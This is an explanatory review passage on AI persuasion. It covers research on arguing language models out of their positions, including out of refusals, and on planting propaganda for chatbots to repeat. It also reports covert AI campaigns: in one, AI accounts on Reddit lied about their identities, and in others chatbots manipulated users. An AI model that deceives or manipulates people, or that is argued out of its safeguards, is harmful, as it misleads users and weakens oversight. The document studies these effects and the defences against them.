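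A search also tends to find the model's mistakes. Among a million candidates, some will seem powerful only because the model is wrong about them, and those are likely to rank highest. Dezfouli and colleagues caution that their network may predict people badly in situations unlike those it learned from, and a search for unusual messages would lead to such situations. A persuader could test the highest-ranked messages on real people, but that would bring back some of the cost and the risk of exposure.

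### Arguing AI systems into new positions

People can change a language model's answers without searching for an unusual input. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier research in which persistent argument led models to generate claims that the Earth is flat.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had AI models talk to each other about moral dilemmas and about requests that one model would accept and the other refuse. GPT-5 switched its stated position in 72.7% of cases when another model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it with information, and Claude Sonnet 4 switched in 27.2%. When the two sides debated instead, the figures were 54.7% and 24.9%. Some switches may be random, since models sometimes give different answers to the same question.

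On a 0–100 scale of agreement, GPT-5 moved by about 29 points under the same kind of persuasion. People who talked to AI in the British policy experiments moved by 12.9 points, though they discussed different questions and had shorter conversations. A good argument about a moral dilemma should sometimes change a model's answer, but it is more worrying if a model can be talked out of refusing a dangerous request.

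The models' actions changed too. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which choosing a particular tool implied a position, and GPT-5 changed its choice in 43.3% of cases after persuasion. Stated positions mostly shifted in the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. This continued shift in actions matters for personal agents.

The models also changed their answers after reading long political texts, even when nobody argued with them. Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political questions, and GPT-5 to 13.5%. When the models looked for material themselves, Grok 4 changed 10.8% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 1.7%, perhaps because they found a wider mix of views. Someone who controls what an AI reads may therefore be able to influence its answers without talking to it.

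These changes come from the text the model is given, not from further training, so starting a new conversation normally undoes them. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could keep them longer. Memory also makes an attacker's search harder, because a stolen copy without the assistant's memories may respond differently.

Kokotajlo thought his curse would be more likely to work on AI systems if ideas spread among them as they do among people. The experiments by Geng and colleagues show that one AI can change another's position, but not that the second then persuades a third. An idea spreads only if both happen. Starting from one agent, if each convinced agent convinced two more, the tenth round would add 1,024 agents, but if every two convinced only one more on average, the idea would soon die out. Agents that are copies of one model may find the same arguments convincing, which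 would help an idea spread. But an agent that books flights has little occasion to pass on its opinions about anything else.

### Planting stories for chatbots to repeat

Many people now get news and other information from AI, so anyone who misleads an AI system may also mislead its users. The best-known alleged attempt involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and other sources. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. It has few human readers, and one of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month.

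NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the network's real audience is AI. Its articles could reach chatbots through training data or web searches. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of 450 answers and debunked them in 48%.

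A third of NewsGuard's prompts were deliberate attempts to produce misinformation, so the 34% figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would see it. The figure also doesn't show that the network was responsible. About 151 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, and some of those debunked the claims. Two of the chatbots never cited sources, which could explain some of the missing links, but others may have found the same stories elsewhere.

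*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found much less repetition. Later audits covered more questions (Greene and Shapiro, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, 2026), subjects with little news coverage (GDI, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026) and an election in Latvia (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, *LLM grooming, measured*, 2026). Their figures differ partly because they counted different things.

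| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | Repeating the claim as fact or with only a mild caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions based on false claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions based on propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
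| GDI | False or contested claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election, in Russian | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 35% |

Greene and Shapiro's audit is the best evidence on how chatbots answer ordinary questions about Ukraine. It collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models, and agreement with Kremlin narratives was even rarer when the questions didn't come from propaganda. Chatbots may also have improved since NewsGuard's first audit. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

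GDI looked for the hardest cases. For example, it asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Mistral Large's answers over eight attempts ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Across all the questions on contested or false claims, Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 20%.

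Alyukov and colleagues attribute such errors to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and not to deliberate manipulation of AI. But the two explanations overlap, because a propagandist who invents an event may be the only person to write about it, and so creates both the void and the story that fills it. The evidence does count against the idea that millions of planted articles have changed models' general view of the war. If they had, Pravda articles and their claims should also turn up in answers to broad questions, but Alyukov and colleagues found references to the network almost only when they asked about narrow or obscure claims.

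The Latvian audit found a different problem. Assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly state-run media and institutions. The sources also appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't be the main explanation. The researchers think the main cause is how the assistants find sources. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated, and an accurate answer can still mislead if a government chose which facts to report.

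None of these audits measured whether users changed their minds, but they show why planting stories might be worthwhile even if it usually fails. Suppose a million people ask chatbots about the war in a month, 1% of them ask about an invented event, and a third of those get an answer that presents it as true. The story would mislead up to 3,300 people, more than three times as many as visited the English-language site in a month. They would also hear it from a chatbot, which they may trust more than an unfamiliar website.

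### Exploits and strong arguments

Pravda's articles are adversarial only in a loose sense, because they are ordinary false stories that reach readers through a machine. An adversarial input in the strict sense works because of a quirk in its target, and small changes can ruin it. Veerabadran and colleagues added a pattern of noise to an image, and turning the pattern upside down removed most of its effect on neural networks, although the amount of noise was the same. A strong argument, by contrast, should still persuade people after rewording.

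Rewording a message is therefore a useful test for an exploit, but not for honesty, because a lie can also stay persuasive when reworded. Search can also serve good purposes, such as helping a health service find the clearest explanation of a vaccine.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that superhuman persuasion doesn't require "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack human thinking as a software exploit hijacks a program. An AI would only need to be substantially better than the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in politics or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, at what they already do. AI's success against champion debaters in ordinary text conversations makes this plausible.

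Linch also counts it as persuasion to change what people expect others to do. Suppose an AI convinces each of a country's generals that all the others support a coup. A general who believes this may reasonably decide that resistance is hopeless, and if enough generals decide this, the coup succeeds.

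## Whether laboratory effects appear in the world

In experiments, AI has changed more minds than champion debaters or professional canvassers, and any political campaign can now buy access to similar models. Yet by late 2026 there was little sign that AI persuasion had swung an election or moved public opinion on a major question. The evidence mostly supports the view that AI can persuade people who talk to it, but that few people want to talk to a campaign's chatbot. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the broader claim that laboratory success doesn't carry over to the real world.

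### The sceptical case

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to a whole conversation, which suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. A canvasser on a doorstep first has to persuade someone not to close the door. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that shifting an established view is harder still.

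These are good reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. But the human persuaders in the same experiments had the same attentive audience, so these reasons don't show that AI would lose its advantage over them.

Human campaigners also achieve little in real elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. The best estimate of their average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months before an election, but the effect faded. They also had some success when an opponent held unusually unpopular views and the campaign had worked hard to find voters who might care.

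Professional canvassers moved opinions about policies by 6.9 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whereas canvassing has almost no effect on votes in general elections. Policy opinions are easier to change than votes, but the difference is still striking. If AI also has almost no effect on general elections, the reason may have more to do with those elections than with AI's ability to persuade.

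Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of the median person and that of the median professional. This estimate is lower than the lab results because it includes skills that the experiments don't test, such as building relationships, holding the public's attention and changing what people think is normal.

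Linch also gives more weight to his impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, but that impression depends on how much people use AI to persuade as well as on how persuasive it is. An excellent tool that campaigns hardly used would leave the same impression as a mediocre one they used constantly.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections in November 2026 were the first in which American campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) drew on news reports, searches for ads with AI disclaimers and the researchers' own checks for AI-generated images. The count rose from 33 ads in May, with about $20 million spent on them, to 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent.

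Political campaigns' known spending on AI-made ads had reached $137 million by 21 October (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The final figure was $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

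The true total is probably higher. In September, ads without an AI disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending the Wesleyan researchers had identified, and they must have missed other such ads. The partisan gap could also be smaller than it looks if Democrats used AI in less noticeable ways.

These figures are weak evidence of how persuasive AI is, though. Most of the money presumably paid for showing the AI-generated ads to people, and campaign staff may have written the messages and used AI only for the pictures. Tadepalli reports that the campaigns acknowledged the ads weren't very effective, but ordinary ads aren't very effective either.

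Text messages match the experiments more closely because the voter can have a conversation with the AI. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) explains that a human nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Candidates using such a system include Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", according to *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026).

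Few voters reply to AI campaign messages. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 of them (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so the texts almost certainly didn't decide the race. In a midterm campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of targeted voters replied.

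Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told Javaid that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. But it also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about 1% of the texts sent. Both could be true if the company texts each person several times or doesn't count a one-word reply as a conversation.

People also decline in settings other than paid texting. According to a summary on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a news feature in *Science* reported that only 73 of 8,000 people, again about 0.9%, were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

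### Reach

Reach is the share of the intended audience that actually receives and attends to a message. A campaign's average effect on everyone it targets is

average shift = reach × effect on the people reached.

If 1.7% of targeted voters reply and 10–20% of those stay for a real conversation, the reach is 0.17–0.34% of targeted voters. The table assumes that each of these people moves by 12.9 points, as people did in the experiments on British policies. The last two rows describe people who consult a chatbot on their own initiative, and their 2-point effect is invented.

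| Situation | Reach | Effect on people reached (points) | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting: 1.7% reply, 10% of them stay | 0.17% | 12.9 | 0.02 |
| Texting: 1.7% reply, 20% of them stay | 0.34% | 12.9 | 0.04 |
| Texting, with Vector's highest figures: 10% reply, 20% of them stay | 2% | 12.9 | 0.26 |
| 15% of voters consult a slightly slanted chatbot | 15% | 2 | 0.30 |
| 30% of adults consult a slightly slanted chatbot | 30% | 2 | 0.60 |

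The estimates in the texting rows are probably too high. The 12.9 points came from conversations of about 14 minutes in which the AI wrote nearly 300 words at a time. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, advises campaigns to have their bots write a sentence and ask a question. In the American election experiment, only about one person in 25 said their voting intention had changed. If 10–20% of the Wisconsin voters who replied had a real conversation, and those conversations worked equally well, the assistant changed 40 to 80 votes.

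Campaigns have other reasons to send such texts. They can learn from the replies what voters care about, and sending messages is cheap. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That estimate includes the cost of reaching people. The saving is useful but not revolutionary.

Low reach also matters much less to someone who needs only a few successes. If a fraudster texts a million people and 0.2% of them have a long conversation, the fraudster has 2,000 potential victims. Taking $10,000 from each of 20 of them would bring in $200,000, although the average effect on the million would be negligible.

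In the table's last row, the chatbot has less than a sixth of the effect on each person that it has in the first two rows, but the average shift is 14 to 27 times as large because people start these conversations themselves, so nobody has to win their attention. *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (Higher Ground Labs, 2026) describes a meeting where campaign professionals heard that 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Another 62% expected to use Google, where they may see an AI summary.

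Some of these voters ask for a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who asked Claude how to stop a Republican candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral race. Claude told the voter to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, but given the question, that advice isn't evidence of a slant. The 0.6-point figure also depends on every popular chatbot leaning the same way. If half leaned left and half leaned right, the average might not move, though their users' views might move further apart.

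A campaign can't easily start such conversations, but it can try to influence the answers. People who monitored chatbots before the California primary found that the chatbots constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements. Only one of the four candidates for governor they tracked had submitted a statement. Submitting one may therefore help a candidate more than texting a million people, and it is legitimate if the statement is accurate.

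### What polling errors can show

Tadepalli considers the election results his strongest evidence. He reasons that if AI messages were changing minds, the side that sent more of them should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Polls miss for many reasons. One party's supporters may be less willing to answer surveys, pollsters may misjudge who will vote, and undecided voters may mostly choose the same side. Suppose that AI ads gained the Republicans half a point after the last polls. Without the ads, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by 4.5 points instead of 4, but nobody could tell from the 4-point miss whether the ads had any effect.

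Timing is another problem for this argument. Two weeks before the election, researchers had already identified nearly three-quarters of the final AI ad spending. If an ad changed someone's mind in September, an October poll would have counted that person as a Republican voter, so the ad would not have caused a polling error.

Democrats also used AI, as in the Wisconsin and West Virginia campaigns. One could use Tadepalli's reasoning to argue that Democrats beat their polls because their chatbots worked. That is very unlikely, given how few people reply to chatbots, but the polling error can't rule it out. The error does count against a huge late effect. If AI had gained Republicans ten points after the last polls, other errors would have had to favour Democrats by fourteen points to produce the actual result.

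An experiment would be a much better test if it avoided the problem of low reach. Suppose researchers texted some voters and not others, then surveyed both groups. To have a good chance of detecting an average shift of 0.03 points, they would need answers from about seven million people in each group, assuming answers vary by about 20 points from person to person. They could instead text everyone and randomly assign those who replied to either a persuasive conversation or one about an unrelated topic. About 700 people in each group would then be enough to detect a 3-point effect. More than 10,000 people replied in Wisconsin, so one large texting campaign could supply the participants.

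### Covert campaigns

Governments and companies can also use AI to persuade people without revealing who is behind the messages. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used its models. The first report described five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a government response or violence. Tadepalli notes that none of the five scored above 2. Many of the operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

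That report is from May 2024, before the models that beat champion debaters existed. OpenAI can also only report operations it catches on its own services, and a careful operator could instead run a freely available model on private computers. The failures are therefore good evidence that AI doesn't make clumsy propagandists effective, but weak evidence about how much it helps skilled ones.

Tadepalli also cites an investigation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, which found hundreds of fake accounts posting against export controls on AI chips and arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that a one-line post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but he offers no measurement. Even if he is right, a congressional aide who reads a hundred such posts without being convinced by any of them might still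 conclude that export controls are unpopular.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), a policy article in *Science* by Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, warns about swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, remember earlier conversations and coordinate with little human supervision. Older bot networks were often detectable because they posted the same text repeatedly. A swarm could vary its messages, join communities over months and create the appearance of a consensus. For example, if 60 people in an online discussion support a new railway line and 40 oppose it, adding 60 swarm accounts that oppose it would make the supporters look like a minority.

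A swarm avoids much of the problem of reach because it posts where people are already reading. However, the article is a warning and does not measure how well swarms work.

The strongest evidence that covert AI can persuade people outside the laboratory comes from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there, which they should not have done. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. According to Linch, the AI accounts did better than 98% of real users. In OpenAI's test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of discussion, GPT-4o had done better than only about 78%.

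The AI lied freely, posing in different comments as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. The lies may explain part of the gap between the two results, but the tests also measured different things. After a public outcry, the researchers abandoned plans to publish. The forum is an unusually favourable place for a persuader, because people who post there have asked for counterarguments and usually read the replies. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how AI would affect people who haven't asked.

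It does show that covert AI can be hard to notice. The accounts were active for months on a forum whose members scrutinise arguments, and its moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

### What would stay hidden

If the most effective covert persuasion goes unnoticed, most known cases will be failures. *AI and the Future of American Politics* suggests that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. It notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven methods while relying heavily on digital advertising. Even lawful users can be secretive. Vector Political told Javaid that its clients don't like to go public, partly because they don't know how voters would react.

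The lack of known successes is stronger evidence if a success would probably have been discovered. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a large and effective covert campaign is under way. If such a campaign would have had a 60% chance of being exposed by now, the lack of any exposure should lower their estimate to 29%. If the chance of exposure was 10%, their estimate should fall only to 47%.

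Secrecy can hide the cause of a change in opinion more easily than the change itself. If AI had moved the American public by ten points on abortion, ordinary polls would show a sudden shift. But pollsters rarely ask about chip exports or the details of AI regulation, and opinions on unfamiliar subjects are also the easiest to change. The lack of visible effects is therefore much more reassuring about big, familiar issues than about obscure ones that matter to a few officials.

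### Kokotajlo's forecast of AI propaganda

In August 2021, a year after his essay on persuasion tools, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a fictional history of the next five years. In it, AI propaganda grows rapidly from 2024, and companies use AI to censor and steer what people read. By 2026 the internet has split into territories for different ideologies, with Western liberals and conservatives using different sets of products.

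Many of Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up well. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely correct. Its author had the impression that the technical predictions were generally more accurate than the ones about society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists the surge in propaganda, the divided internet and AI's effect on political views among the things he got wrong.

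Kokotajlo largely agrees. "I think I basically missed this," he tells Collier (2026) of the propaganda in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He thinks it happened, but less than he had feared. He also says he was "probably just wrong about this overall". Nardo quotes this but leaves out the end of the sentence, where Kokotajlo adds that he thinks it's uncertain. He has "huge error bars" on the influence of bots, which he thinks could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing.

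He is uncertain partly because of his own behaviour. When he wants to know what ordinary people think about something, he reads comments on Reddit and Twitter and assumes they are representative, even though he knows bots could easily exploit this.

He isn't sure why the forecast failed. His usual explanation was that governments, companies and campaigns had been slower to use the technology than he feared, but he told Collier that this might not be true. He also suggests that he relied too much on a trend that reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be steering political debate to the left. He expected AI to make them better at this, and conservatives to respond by building their own platforms. Instead, some companies became more neutral and others moved towards Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed.

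Kokotajlo doubts that AI companies are secretly steering their users' politics, partly because no whistleblower has come forward. He also sees a technical obstacle, since a company would have to measure whether it had changed someone's mind and then train its AI on the result. In his 2021 scenario, he imagined doing this with random polling, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since done something similar by surveying people before and after conversations. A company with hundreds of millions of users could get the same kind of data by asking a small fraction of them a few questions.

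## Defences and how well they work

A society can try to reduce the effect of AI persuasion by preparing the people who receive the messages, checking the messages, giving people assistants that watch for manipulation, changing how developers build AI systems, or outlawing some uses. Short warnings have shown the most promising results so far, roughly halving chatbots' effect on political opinions. Labels that only identify the persuader as an AI made almost no difference.

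### Labels and warnings

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans were shown a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by about 0.1 points, and a true difference of more than 2 points is unlikely.

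Labels work no better in conversations with chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only what they read about it differed.

| What participants read | Average shift in support (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
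| The label, the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The longer disclosure added new information, including that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose. That detail may have caused much of the drop, since a hidden purpose is more alarming than an open one, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the disclosure.

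A label might still protect people by making them leave the conversation. In the field experiment on loan renewals, customers who were told at the start that they were dealing with a chatbot bought far less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges, so their study could not detect people who would otherwise have left.

A general warning about language models can make people more resistant to AI persuasion, even if they don't know a particular chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that language models make mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in attitudes by an estimated 48% (probably between 37% and 60%). Telling people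 which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference. The absolute reductions were modest, at 1.8 points in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second.

The warning did not measurably reduce people's general trust in AI, but the experiments don't show whether it also made people more resistant to accurate arguments. If it did, it would reduce the influence of a health service's chatbot as much as a propagandist's, and society might gain little.

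Disclosing a chatbot's instructions also works only if the persuader is honest about them. If one campaign obeys a disclosure rule and its rival secretly breaks it, the figures above suggest that the rival's chatbot would be twice as persuasive. The honest campaign would also look worse, since participants who read the instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A general warning doesn't rely on the persuader's honesty, because a school, a newspaper or the company that runs the chatbot can give it.

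Both kinds of warning came immediately before a single conversation. People may stop noticing a warning they see every day, and a persuader could exploit it by agreeing that AI is often biased and then offering a list of sources. Vaguer disclosures may not work at all. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence.

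Warnings also seem to work poorly against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who learned that a chatbot was sycophantic trusted it slightly less and were slightly less likely to want to use it again, but the warning had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. One possible explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot supports what people already think, so keeping their opinion doesn't protect them from its influence. The chatbots in the political experiments mostly argued against people's existing views, so a suspicious person could simply keep their opinion.

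### Inoculation

Inoculation means showing people a weakened form of a manipulative technique, with a rebuttal, before someone uses the technique on them. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* explains that researchers often call this "prebunking", although some use that word for any advance warning. For example, a lesson might show parents the anti-vaccine campaigner's four true stories, then explain what the stories leave out.

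Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation helps people tell reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies they cite, with 7,286 participants, people who had learned about emotional manipulation got better at identifying it, but they got no better at telling true from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

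The lesson may also fail to carry over to ordinary browsing, where nobody asks people to look for tricks. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this with emotional content in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* and found that inoculation had limited effect. Inoculation also wears off, so a school would have to repeat the lesson. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that reminders can make the effect last longer.

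The biggest weakness of inoculation is that it teaches people to spot particular techniques. If an audience has learned to distrust emotional language, a campaign can switch to another technique. The most effective instruction in the large British experiment was to provide facts and evidence, and a long list of facts looks like what careful readers have learned to want. Inoculation against AI persuasion would therefore have to teach people to ask what a message leaves out, which is harder than noticing an angry tone.

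### Fact-checks, notes and proof of origin

People rarely notice which of a chatbot's claims are wrong, so someone else has to check them. Researchers disagree about how much corrections help. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies on science misinformation found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

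AI has made fact-checking much easier. Researchers have used AI models with web search to rate hundreds of thousands of claims made by chatbots, more than any newsroom could. But fact-checkers can't correct false claims in private conversations they don't see. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can also tell each person a different false story.

X uses crowd-sourced notes, which are short corrections to posts that volunteers write and rate. It displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This stops one political side from using notes to attack the other, but it also means that the most divisive posts may never get a note, and that others get one only after many people have read them. A swarm of AI accounts could try to get a misleading note displayed by building up rating records on both sides, then all rating the note as helpful.

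With proof of origin, a camera or editing program attaches a signed digital record to a picture so that viewers can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. This could expose a fake photograph, but a genuine one can still illustrate a false story. Marking the fakes may also make the genuine ones too convincing. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But people also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more receptive to false claims with unlabelled, human-made ones. A propagandist could exploit this by using real photographs.

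### Chatbots that argue for and against conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also correct false beliefs by talking to the person who holds them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20%. In the first of the two experiments, it fell 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 100-point scale.

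The effect had not detectably shrunk two months later, whereas the policy arguments in the British experiments lost more than half their effect in one month. Perhaps people who have learned that a piece of evidence is wrong have little reason to believe it again, while a policy always has arguments on both sides. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview changed their minds somewhat.

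In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about these results, because the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, according to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. That September, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, which had 2,094 participants instead of 2,190 and showed the same reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

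Chatbots can also reduce belief in new conspiracy theories, though less effectively than for older ones. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with the chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the chatbot relied less on evidence and more often urged people to wait for it. Evidence is mixed on whether the conversations made people less suspicious of later events.

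The same method can also create false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. The table shows how far their belief moved on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
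|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the chatbot had no clear advantage when it argued for the truth. Participants even rated GPT-4o's arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against one. A chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories can therefore talk people into them if its instructions are changed. Funding such a chatbot as a defence also shows others how to build one that spreads conspiracy theories.

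Some details are more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants in the last experiment also drafted social media posts. After hearing the case against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with every model. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of false ideas, but the posts in this experiment were imaginary.

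Corrections also worked. When a second conversation rebutted each of GPT-4o's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came immediately, from a chatbot that knew exactly what the first one had said, and the researchers admitted they had misled the participant, which a real propagandist won't do.

### Assistants that filter or flag manipulation

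An assistant that reads along with a conversation could supply corrections before the user acts on what a chatbot says. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one that alerts users when a chatbot flatters them, pushes a brand or otherwise tries to steer them. They tested it on 150 people, who planned a trip and researched a presentation with chatbots that followed manipulative scripts. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the assistant and 53.7% when it alerted them as the manipulation happened.

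Neither a briefing beforehand nor an alert that required a written answer clearly helped, but with only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a useful effect. People with the assistant were no better at flagging manipulation themselves, and 80% of all participants never flagged any. Those with the assistant may have treated an alert as a reason to hesitate without working out what was wrong.

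Two other experiments had similar results. *LLM Wardens* (2026) found that a manipulative model succeeded less often when a second model privately advised the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found that showing people a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation reduced how far their beliefs shifted. It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the quality of the advice and how much from the mere presence of a monitor. If it comes mostly from the monitor's presence, it will probably fade as people get used to having one.

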